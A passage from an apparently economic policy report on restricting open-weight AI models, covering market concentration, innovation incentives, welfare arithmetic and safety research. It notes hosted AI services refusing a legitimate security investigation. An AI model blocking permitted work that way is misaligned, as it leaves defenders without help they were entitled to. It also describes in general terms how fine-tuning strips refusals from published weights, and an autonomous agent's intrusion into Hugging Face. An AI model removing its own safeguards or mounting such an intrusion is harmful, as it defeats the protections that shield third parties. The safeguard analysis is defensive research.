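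Companies that sell processors or cloud computing can gain from supporting open-weight models. The newsletter A Letter a Day puts Nvidia's investment in these models at $26 billion and explains it as a way to protect demand for its processors. When Meta released a Llama model for commercial use in 2023, Microsoft offered it to customers even though it was also OpenAI's partner. A spokesperson quoted by NTIA said that a choice of models would help keep Microsoft the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". Firms can also gain by setting the standard. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes firms that publish models early so that others build on their technology, which makes it easier for the firms to bring later improvements into their own products.

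When a company publishes weights to help its other businesses, users still get a free model, and a welfare test should count that benefit whatever the motive. But the concentration index for models can fall while the publisher's position in chips, cloud or advertising grows stronger. NTIA warned that open weights can create an impression of more competition while a few companies keep most of the computing power and skilled staff. A regulator should therefore check those other markets before concluding that a release has reduced concentration.

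A company can also stop publishing weights once doing so is no longer profitable. Azoulay and colleagues doubted in 2024 that Meta's commitment to openness would last, and Alderson reports that Meta did not publish the weights of its later Muse Spark models.

### Harms that prices leave out

High concentration matters to consumers largely because it can raise prices. A welfare calculation that already includes the higher prices would count the same harm twice if it also penalized concentration. In the contract-review example of the previous section, the restriction left a single seller, who raised the price from $1 to $6 and caused a deadweight loss of $12.5 million a year. The index for that market would have risen to 10,000, but the deadweight loss already measures the harm from that concentration.

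Other harms of concentration would remain even if the monopolist charged $1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits as a separate risk category. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its position. It is hard to say how likely AI developers are to do this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

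Depending on one developer can also harm users. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it or change its terms, whereas a hospital with its own copy of an open model can keep using it. Open weights reduce this dependence but don't remove it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how a company that adapts and runs a model learns things that are useful mainly for that family of models, which ties it to the same developer's next release. Shared public tools can make it easier to switch to another developer's models.

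Concentration also increases the risk that many users lose service at once. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year and all hospitals rely on one developer, there is a 2 per cent chance that they all lose the service. If the hospitals are spread evenly over four developers whose failures are unrelated, each hospital still faces a 2 per cent risk, so the expected number affected is the same, but the chance that all four developers fail in the same year is about one in six million. Spreading hospitals across developers therefore helps only if simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number of separate ones, as they surely would when patients have nowhere else to go.

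For failures of this sort, it again matters whether one counts hosts or developers. Ten hosts of the same model protect users against a fire in one data centre, but not against a flaw in the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that everyone who builds on a published model inherits its vulnerabilities. NTIA warned that a sufficiently popular open-weight model could create its own monoculture, meaning reliance on one or a few models across many uses. There are signs of this in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Alibaba's Qwen family made up nearly half of the open-weight selections in the papers it examined.

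Each of these harms needs to be counted exactly once in the welfare expression. The expected cost of ordinary failures can go into the yearly harm H(t), unless the benefit b(t) already includes a premium for resilience. A permanent loss of political control belongs in the irreversible loss I. Nobody has a reliable dollar figure for it, so a regulator might do better to describe it separately than to include a guess in the total.

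### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some people who worry about dangerous AI see an advantage in concentration. A regulator can inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty, and large firms have reputations to protect and experience with official scrutiny. Three companies could also more easily agree to slow down, if competition law allowed it. And a developer with a comfortable lead is under less pressure to skip another month of testing than one with a rival close behind.

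But a small number of companies may still race hard. Two equally strong firms have a strong incentive to hurry if each expects to dominate the market by winning. If Zingales is right about political power, large firms are also better able to resist regulators. Azoulay and colleagues add that strict safety requirements could themselves strengthen the leaders, much as the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, increased concentration among web service providers.

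Safety measures can also be hard to distinguish from the exclusion of rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 widely but gave only selected partners access to a second model, Claude Mythos Preview. Besanson added this kind of tiered access to the economic model as a separate way to disadvantage competitors. If only some companies can use the best model, they gain a lead that competition among widely released models doesn't erode. The selected partners benefit even if the danger that justifies limited access is real.

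A restriction on publishing weights may not reduce the number of developers. A company that can no longer publish may sell closed access instead, and foreign developers may carry on as before. The restriction would more reliably reduce the number of people who can run and alter a model without supervision. That may be a good reason to impose it, because monitoring the use of published weights is difficult, as Bengio and colleagues note. But the benefit is less misuse, which is already included in H(t) and I, so a regulator should not count it again as a benefit of concentration.

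## Effects on investment and the pace of innovation

In the contract-review example, a restriction moved $30 million a year from users to a single seller. If the seller's owners keep the money, this is only a transfer. But training a leading model is expensive, and a developer may not train one if other companies can sell access to it from the first day. If the seller spends the $30 million on a better model, users may later gain more than they lost.

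Publication can also speed up innovation, because outsiders can adapt a published model and use what they learn to build new ones. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 150,000 published derivatives, according to a Hugging Face count cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. A restriction may therefore increase the money available for training while reducing what outsiders can do with the trained models.

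### Competition and innovation in economic theory

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that temporary market power rewards firms for innovating. Firms take the risk because they expect unusually high profits until others copy the product. On this view, publishing weights looks harmful because copying starts at once.

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, since a new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a better model would raise the profit of a monopolist selling a contract-review model from $30 million a year to $40 million. The improvement is worth $10 million a year to the monopolist, but up to $40 million to a newcomer who could take over the market. But Arrow's newcomer can charge for the invention, so the argument supports competition between developers more clearly than it supports free copying.

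In his 1969 analysis of patents, William Nordhaus treated exclusivity as a matter of degree. A longer patent encourages invention but keeps prices high for longer. The best length is the one at which the benefit of slightly more invention equals the extra deadweight loss. In the contract-review example, each year of exclusivity earns the developer $30 million and causes a deadweight loss of $12.5 million. If the model cost $60 million to train, two years would pay for it (ignoring interest) and cause $25 million of deadweight loss. A third year would add another $12.5 million of loss after the developer had recovered its costs.

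This reasoning favours a delay before publication over a permanent ban, at least where investment is the only concern. But unlike a patent, which stops rivals from using the same invention, withholding weights doesn't stop anyone from training an equally good model, so a developer's exclusivity could end much sooner than the regulator planned.

Both Schumpeter and Arrow may be right, at different levels of competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. In their theory, competition encourages firms with equally good technology to innovate but discourages firms that have fallen behind. It also tends to widen the gap between leaders and followers, so the discouraging effect eventually outweighs the encouraging one. A 2002 version of the paper tested the theory on the US patents of British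 firms.

It is hard to say where AI lies on this curve. Leading developers are close enough to each other that a cheap open-weight rival might push them to innovate more, whereas a small company might give up. Besides intensifying competition, publishing weights gives followers technology they would otherwise have had to develop, which the inverted U doesn't account for.

### How a small change in growth can decide the result

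Uncertainty about innovation would matter less if its effects were small compared with those of prices. They may not be. If a yearly surplus B grows at a rate g for ever and the discount rate ρ is higher than g, its present value is

B / (ρ − g)

Suppose AI models produce a surplus of 100 a year (the unit could be billions of dollars), which grows by 3 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 8 per cent. The present value is 100 / 0.05, or 2,000. A restriction then cuts the surplus by 5 per cent at once, to 95. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what happens to growth:

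| Growth with the restriction | Present value | Change from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75% | 1,810 | −190 |
| 3% | 1,900 | −100 |
| 3.25% | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3.5% | 2,111 | +111 |

The restriction needs to raise growth by only a quarter of a percentage point to break even. If it lowers growth by the same amount, the total loss is nearly twice the static loss of 100. In general, the required increase in growth is the percentage cut in surplus multiplied by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, here 5 per cent of 5 points. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a tenth of a point would be enough.

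These illustrative numbers assume that the change in growth is permanent. Even at the break-even rate, for about 20 years the yearly surplus stays below what it would have been without the restriction. If the faster growth lasted only ten years, the restriction would have to raise growth by about 0.65 points to break even. When regulators are told that faster innovation will offset the losses from exclusivity, they should therefore ask how long the extra growth is expected to last.

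Nobody can currently measure the effect of open weights on growth to within a quarter of a percentage point. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic impact of open-weight models, so they turned to related fields. They cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's GDP, and that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national GDP in the long run. Neither figure is about model weights, and both describe an increase in the level of GDP, while the calculation needs a permanent increase in its growth rate.

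Evidence from financial markets is also inconclusive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* compares movements in bond yields around the release of open and closed models. Attributing these movements to the releases requires assuming that the release dates were unrelated to anything else that moved yields. Closed models tend to be more advanced, and Chinese developers publish weights more often than American ones, so a difference between open and closed releases may not be due to openness.

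A regulator could know the 5 per cent static loss exactly and still not know whether the restriction was a good idea, because that depends on whether a small effect that nobody has measured well is positive or negative.

### Research activity after the release of Llama

The most direct evidence on how open weights affect innovation comes from Meta's first Llama model. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) asked whether its release only replaced worse open models or also led people to do more research. Replacing worse models would improve the technology once, but more research could also speed up later progress, which is the kind of change that matters most in the growth example.

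Habibi measured research activity by counting contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code. The study compared about 6,400 people who had worked on code for language-model papers with about 4,800 contributors to large projects unrelated to AI. It covered 21 weeks around the announcement of Llama on 24 February 2023 and excluded Meta staff. It compared each person's weekly contributions with their earlier average.

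Activity among the language-model researchers fell in the first week, probably because they were trying out the new model, and then rose for several weeks. Habibi estimates an increase of 40 to 140 per cent relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. Academics accounted for most of the increase in contributions to public code, with no clear change among researchers in industry.

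The increase may not all be due to Llama. Language-model research was already growing quickly, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later. Habibi repeated the analysis using only data from before GPT-4's release and still found an increase, though a smaller one. But the study has no record of who used Llama, and Habibi disclaims strong causal conclusions. The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret. It averages percentage changes, so people who had contributed little before can have a large influence on it. It also measures edits to code, and more edits don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

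This result is also limited as evidence against restrictions because the study can't separate the effect of publication from that of controlled access. Meta had offered the weights only to researchers who applied, so some of the increase might have happened without the leak.

Company involvement seems to encourage outside work on open-source code as well. Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects and found that outside contributions increased after a company joined and stayed higher over the following year. If a restriction led companies to abandon open projects, outside contributors might do less too. However, this evidence concerns shared code, which a restriction on weights might not affect.

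There is less evidence on whether publication discourages investment. In Habibi's simulations, small and large firms both find it worthwhile to develop a new model when the free alternatives are poor, but only large firms do once a good open-weight model exists. This is consistent with Schumpeter, but it follows partly from Habibi's assumption that a new model costs more to develop when the existing open one is better. None of these studies measures how much less a developer spends on training when it expects weights to be public.

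### Why developers publish

The effect of a restriction also depends on which models developers would have published without it. Habibi looked at 86 models with scores out of 100 on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open model of its time, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Once Habibi took this lead into account, the model's absolute quality made almost no difference. Commercial developers were less likely to publish than other organisations, although Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies.

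Habibi explains this with a model of a company that can either charge outsiders for access or publish and let them help improve the technology. Fees are worth more to a company with a large lead, while outside help is worth more to one with a small lead, because few customers would pay it much. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, using a different model in which a sufficiently good system earns enough without outside improvements. More recently, Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, while Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.

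A company's willingness to publish rises and then falls with its size, in another inverted U. A small company has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to charge fees. A company with many products gains more from outside improvements, but one that owns most of the possible uses can do most of the improving itself and needs outsiders less. This curve comes from a simulation, with parameter values that Habibi says readers shouldn't take literally, and the data on 86 models don't test it.

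Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate how much developers gain from openness now and how much they expect to gain later. They used data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 models published by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six aspects of openness, including its licence, its documentation and how easily others could fine-tune it. They then estimated how openness affected the number of downstream developers who built on a model, and how that number was related to the quality of the owner's next model. An extra hundred downstream developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

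Jamison and Yu used these estimates to infer what payoffs would make the observed choices profitable. The immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, such as the risk that competitors would copy the model. They concluded that developers must expect most of the return later, through better models and more users. On this view, publishing is an investment in innovation, and a ban would remove one reason to make that investment.

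That conclusion depends on several assumptions. Jamison and Yu inferred the costs rather than observing them. They chose a value for the immediate benefit per user, picked the cost figures that best fitted developers' choices, and then estimated the benefits again with those costs held fixed. Other starting values changed the estimates greatly, though future benefits still made up the larger share. A developer that published for political reasons, or to sell more cloud computing, could also appear to be investing in its next model.

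The study is also of limited use for judging a ban because all 95 models already had public weights. Its estimates concern how open a published model is and provide little direct evidence on whether to publish at all. They are also estimates of private returns. A developer might expect a large future profit because its next model will be better or because it will take customers from a rival, but only the better model adds to total surplus.

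Jamison and Yu's results help to identify who gains from openness. They estimate that more openness attracts more downstream developers to weak models, but that the effect shrinks as quality rises and turns negative above a quality score of about 0.43. The best model in the sample scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that good models need so much computing power that fewer people can adapt them locally. If so, the most advanced published models may be the ones that the fewest outsiders can build on.

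### When developers change their prices in response

A rule about openness can also change what a developer charges. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Fasheng Xu and three colleagues, November 2026 version) studies a requirement to be as open as possible, the opposite of a ban, and shows how its effect on prices could make a well-meant rule harmful.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, a single developer chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η₁. Openness includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. An application company, such as one offering a contract-review service, then decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the developer's AI model. In the second period, a rival developer offers a competing AI model at the low fee, and the application company can stay or switch.

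The cost of adaptation in the first period is cQ₁² / (1 + η₁), where c is a constant, so more openness makes it cheaper. In the second period, the company's experience reduces the cost of staying by a factor of 1 + kQ₁. The number k measures how much the company learns that is useful only with the first developer's models. But the developer's earlier disclosures also reduce the cost of switching, by a factor of 1 + η₁, because the company can reuse public tools and information with the rival's model. If the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the company stays when

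kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The first developer therefore has three strategies worth considering. Xu and colleagues call them Harvest, Defend and Dominate. With the parameter values they use in one of their illustrations, the strategies apply at the following levels of k:

| Strategy | k | First fee | First-period openness | Later supplier | Welfare effect of mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | High | Full | Rival | None |
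| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | High | Low | First developer | Gain |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | Low | Fairly high | First developer | Gain up to about 0.257, then loss |

Under Harvest, the developer makes what money it can before losing the customer. Under Defend, it limits openness to make switching harder. Under Dominate, it charges little at first to encourage the customer to gain experience with its models, which lets the developer be more open without losing the customer.

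A mandate for full openness leaves the outcome unchanged under Harvest and improves it under Defend, because adaptation costs less while the fee stays the same. Under Dominate, full openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer can't keep the customer whatever it charges. The developer no longer has a reason to offer a low fee, so it raises the fee and takes its profit immediately.

At k = 0.26, for example, the mandate reduces first-period welfare from 29.6 to 16.6 (in the model's own units) because the higher fee discourages adaptation. Second-period welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5 because the rival's model is cheaper to adapt. Total welfare falls by about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

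In this illustration, the trap occurs only in about the top 4 per cent of the range of k that the model allows. Since the parameter values are invented, this figure is little guide to how common the trap would be in practice. Xu and colleagues also show that the trap can disappear if the company can use its experience with a rival's model. If the rival has to pay to enter the market, a mandate can raise welfare by making entry possible, but the loss can remain when entry is cheap.

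A mandate to publish can lower welfare, but it doesn't follow that a ban on publication must raise it. A ban that kept η₁ close to zero would make the condition for staying very easy to meet, so it could strengthen the first developer's hold on its customers. The model also holds the quality of the underlying AI systems fixed and leaves out research spending, so it can't show whether exclusivity funds better systems.

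The price response still applies to a ban. Nagle and Yue's reverse exercise leaves out the rise in closed developers' fees, but a ban could also prompt some developers to lower their fees to win customers they can now keep. A regulator who assumes fees will stay the same could therefore get even the sign of the effect wrong. Habibi's analysis gives another reason why open rivals can hold fees down. Customers who leave for an open model help to improve it, so a closed developer may charge less to slow its rival's progress.

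### Why a developer's own choice can be wrong

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights compares the fees it would lose with the benefits it expects. This comparison leaves out users' savings, other companies' inventions and most of the harm from misuse, so the developer may publish weights that it would be better for society to withhold, or the reverse.

The following two examples are invented, with amounts in millions of dollars a year. One developer has a model that is good at reviewing contracts and of little use to criminals. Another has a model that is good at finding software flaws, and hopes publishing the weights will draw customers away from its rivals.

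| Effect of publishing | Contract model | Flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Fees the developer loses | −50 | −50 |
| Developer's later gains | +30 | +60 |
| **Developer's total** | **−20** | **+10** |
| Fees users save | +50 | +50 |
| Value of new use | +15 | +15 |
| Value to outside researchers and companies | +20 | +20 |
| Profit rivals lose | 0 | −40 |
| Expected harm to third parties | −10 | −70 |
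| **Society's total** | **+55** | **−15** |

The developer of the contract model keeps it closed because publishing would cost it $20 million, even though society would gain $55 million. The developer of the flaw-finding model publishes it because it expects to gain $10 million, even though society loses $15 million. Much of that expected gain is profit its rivals would lose. If the rivals would have spent that profit on research, society loses more than $15 million.

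The same conflict of interest affects what developers ask regulators to do. In Habibi's simulations, a company with a small lead benefits from a productive open-source community, while a company with a large lead does better when that community is weak and so has a reason to lobby for limits on publication. A regulator should want evidence for that company's safety arguments from someone who doesn't profit from the limits, although the conflict of interest doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. A developer that publishes to gain market share is biased against limits.

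Regulators can also use incentives rather than bans to influence whether developers publish weights. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, whether a developer responds more to a tougher penalty for staying closed or to a stricter definition of "open" depends on the model's quality. The same incentive might therefore persuade one developer to publish and have no effect on another.

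A restriction can correct only one of the two errors in the table. It can stop the release of the flaw-finding model, but it can't make the other developer publish the contract model. A rule broad enough to cover both kinds of model may also stop a third developer from publishing a contract model that it would otherwise have released.

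## Effects on the pace of safety work

In the previous section's invented example, publishing the flaw-finding model causes $70 million a year of expected harm to third parties, but that figure depends on how well prepared they are. If software maintainers had already fixed most of the flaws the model can find, the harm might be only $10 million, and publication would benefit society by $45 million a year instead of costing it $15 million. A restriction can speed up or slow down this kind of preparation.

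Safety-relevant progress is work that reduces the harm from AI at a given level of capability. It includes:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer
- evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves under attack
- durable safeguards, which keep working when somebody tries to remove them
- patched software, meaning fixes that maintainers have written, checked and installed

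### Why faster progress is the wrong measure

Publication can speed up research without making anyone safer. Suppose a published model brings a safeguard forward by three months and the dangerous capability it protects against forward by six. If the capability would have come first anyway, publication leaves people unprotected for three months longer.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose that governments and funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase a particular risk and advancing those that reduce it, as low-emission technologies do for climate change. Risk-reducing technologies can defend against the harm, as a software patch does, make the risky technology itself safer, or replace it with something less dangerous. In a forum post, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*,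 they credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

The approach works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think this is sometimes possible. Model weights are a difficult case because one person can use them to build a safeguard and another can use the same weights to build a more dangerous model. Governments can also support some safety work even if no weights are published, for instance by paying maintainers to fix software. A regulator should therefore ask how much publishing weights would add to what such funding could achieve.

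### How long people are exposed

If a safeguard is 24 months away and the capability it protects against will be widespread in 18, people will be exposed for 6 months. A restriction on publishing weights that delays the capability's spread by 6 months would eliminate this exposure, provided safety work continues at the same speed.

But some safety researchers need the weights. If the restriction slows their work by a fifth, the safeguard takes 24 / 0.8 = 30 months, and people are again exposed for 6 months. The result changes quickly with the size of the slowdown:

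| Policy | Safeguard ready (month) | Capability widespread (month) | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Restriction, no slowdown | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Restriction, slowdown of a tenth | 26.7 | 24 | 2.7 |
| Restriction, slowdown of a fifth | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Restriction, slowdown of a third | 36 | 24 | 12 |

These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other cases. If a safeguard is S months away and safety work loses a fraction x of its speed, the safeguard arrives S·x / (1 − x) months late. When the capability comes before the safeguard, as it does here, the restriction shortens exposure only if it delays the capability by longer than it delays the safeguard. For a safeguard 60 months away, a slowdown of about 9 per cent cancels the benefit of delaying the capability by 6 months. Restrictions therefore look better when a safeguard is nearly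 ready.

In the table's scenario, safety work slows from the first month. A narrower restriction might apply only to the dangerous model, from month 18 to month 24. Safety researchers would then lose a fifth of six months' work, or 1.2 months, and exposure would fall from 6 months to 1.2. This is a strong reason to prefer a narrow, temporary restriction to a broad one, provided the narrow one delays the capability just as long.

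The harm from six months of exposure can also depend on when those months fall. By month 24, attackers may have better tools, or hospitals may have replaced their oldest computers. In the welfare expression, this harm belongs in H(t).

### What researchers do with published weights

An interpretability researcher may want to suppress the internal signals that seem to make a model refuse a request, and then see whether it still refuses. A hosted service that returns only answers doesn't allow this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also points out that published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims about safety.

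*Modelpedia* (2026) offers some evidence on how much access to weights matters for research. It used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It separated findings based on changing something inside a model from those based on comparisons or on describing a pattern. For closed models, the share based on such changes was close to zero. The share varied more widely among open-weight models, though most findings about those models also rested on comparisons. The catalogue covers AI research in general and draws only on the roughly 15 per cent of papers that a keyword score ranked as most relevant.

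A much larger study, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identifies 157,446 scientific papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors used language models in their research. In 2026, 44 per cent of the papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87 per cent included at least one open-weight family. These shares cover all fields of science, and there seems to be no comparable count for safety research alone. They also don't show how many researchers needed an open-weight model, since someone who chose one because it was cheap could perhaps do the same work with a closed model.

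Safety researchers do not always need the newest weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models and compared the models studied with those that developers were publishing at the time. The published models were 2.7 times as large as the studied ones in 2019–2020 and 10.3 times as large in 2024. A ban covering only the largest models would thus have left many of these researchers with the weights they were using.

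If some risks appear only in large models, safety research on smaller ones may miss them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

### What structured access can replace

A developer can keep its weights private and still let selected researchers do more than ordinary customers can. Such arrangements are known as structured access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

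| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the outputs | Look for dangerous abilities |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token | Measure abilities with less random variation |
| White-box | Also examine all internal activity and fine-tune the model | Test whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability |

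Researchers could in principle do much of the white-box work through a special interface, without holding the weights. But outside evaluators usually get black-box access and little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, a research organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper access as "currently highly limited", and developers decide who gets it. A 2023 report, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, proposed special research interfaces as an alternative to publishing weights, and called them "not yet fully realized".

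Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators deep access to their models. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that a leak from an evaluator could show attackers how to get round the model's safeguards. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely manage these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and logs of each visitor's activity. Tools that would allow deep access while protecting the weights still need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

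Even generous access goes only to the people a developer selects. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing researchers by field of expertise may exclude unforeseen contributions. A company may also hesitate to admit its critics. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests that an independent body with several kinds of members could decide who gets access instead. Özcan and colleagues propose letting credentialed researchers download the weights of models that are too dangerous to publish but scientifically valuable. Researchers could then run nearly any experiment, but each download would create another copy that somebody could steal.

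Structured access is therefore a better substitute for published weights in evaluations planned in advance than in open-ended research. In the exposure example, if structured access reduced the slowdown from a fifth to a tenth, the restriction would cut exposure to 2.7 months instead of leaving it at 6. A regulator could require such access as a condition of keeping a model closed.

### Safeguards that survive a download

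A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best protections added after a model's main training fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning when independent testers attack them. Each step is one small update to the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

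The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a suspect list. The strict version discarded all of them, about 8 per cent of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

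The filtered models did badly on questions about hazardous biology and about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the competing safeguards could withstand. The questions tested harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, so the results don't directly measure whether somebody could use the model to make a weapon.

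Filtering leaves a large gap in protection, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard helped against this, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Their models were also small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters.

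Filtering may work less well for other models and skills. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They also doubt that developers can easily filter out skills such as hacking, which overlap with useful ones. An attack that takes thousands of steps may still cost only tens of dollars. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on one class of training-time protections and recommends work on cryptography and model design instead.

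Few developers test their safeguards by deliberately fine-tuning a model for harmful uses before publishing it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of such a test before release. OpenAI, its developer, said the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, but Bengio and colleagues still see a key gap in the evidence on how well such safeguards work in the real world.

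*Deep Ignorance* depended on published weights. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to compile the list of suspect terms, and they published their own models so others could study them. But the researchers didn't need the most capable weights available, so restricting only frontier models would probably not have stopped them.

It is also debatable how much a regulator should worry about slowing research on tamper-resistant models. Society needs these models mainly because developers publish weights. If a restriction kept dangerous weights private, tamper-resistant safeguards would matter less, though they would still help after a theft. If foreign developers kept publishing, the safeguards would matter as much as before.

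### Defenders who need their own copy

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models. The security team needed to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading models through commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

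The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in house also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

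The case shows that a downloadable model can help in an emergency when hosted services refuse to. It doesn't show how much published weights help defenders overall, for several reasons:

- Hugging Face didn't name the services or report a matched comparison. Commey notes that nobody has estimated how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result.
- Nobody knows how often hosted services block legitimate security work. This case became famous partly because it was surprising, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the company's response drew even more attention than the attack.
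- The same weights are available to attackers, and one defender's experience reveals nothing about how much they gain.

There may also be ways to help such defenders without publishing weights. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give selected defenders access to their most capable cyber models. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, with a separate workspace and tamper-evident logs. This would deal with the refusals, but the records would still go to an outside company. To avoid that, Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep an approved model on their own machines. The model needn't be publicly downloadable.

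These alternatives work best for organisations that a developer can identify beforehand. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may not qualify, or may not know that help is available.

### Using the time that withholding buys

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is an early example of researchers using a delay in publication. OpenAI announced the model in 2019 and published the weights of its largest version 264 days later. In the meantime, it gave partner institutions access so that they could study the model's biases and develop ways to detect text it generates. Casper and colleagues add that releasing a model in stages lets its developer watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights.

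A developer gains little time by withholding weights if others soon publish an equivalent model. Commey describes July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 tests the gap was six to ten months, though that range comes from internal results without a public breakdown by model. If defenders need a year to install patches, a lead of four to seven months will leave many of them unprotected. The value of waiting also depends on whether attackers or defenders find a substitute first, which a later section models.

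Open competition can also shorten the time available for safety work. Habibi found that language-model research in general increased after Llama's release, not only safety research. A restriction might slow this research, but it might also give closed developers more revenue to train their next models.

Either effect would change the exposure example. With the slowdown still at a fifth, the safeguard would arrive in month 30. Exposure would fall from 6 months to 3 if weaker competition delayed the capability by another three months, to month 27, but would rise to 9 months if extra revenue instead brought the capability forward by three months, to month 21.

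There seems to be no causal estimate of how much publishing or withholding weights changes the pace of safety work. The slowdown of a fifth is therefore an assumption, and the studies above don't provide a better number. An analyst could adapt Habibi's method and compare safety researchers with others before and after a major release. But researchers may move to the new model from other safety projects, so a clear increase in papers about it wouldn't prove that safety work as a whole had sped up.

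### Measuring the pace of safety work

While better evidence is missing, regulators could still track indicators such as the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a patch that maintainers have tested and found to work. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-assisted reports of flaws and pass them to defenders. It might eventually provide data on patch times, though Commey notes that the announcement gave none.

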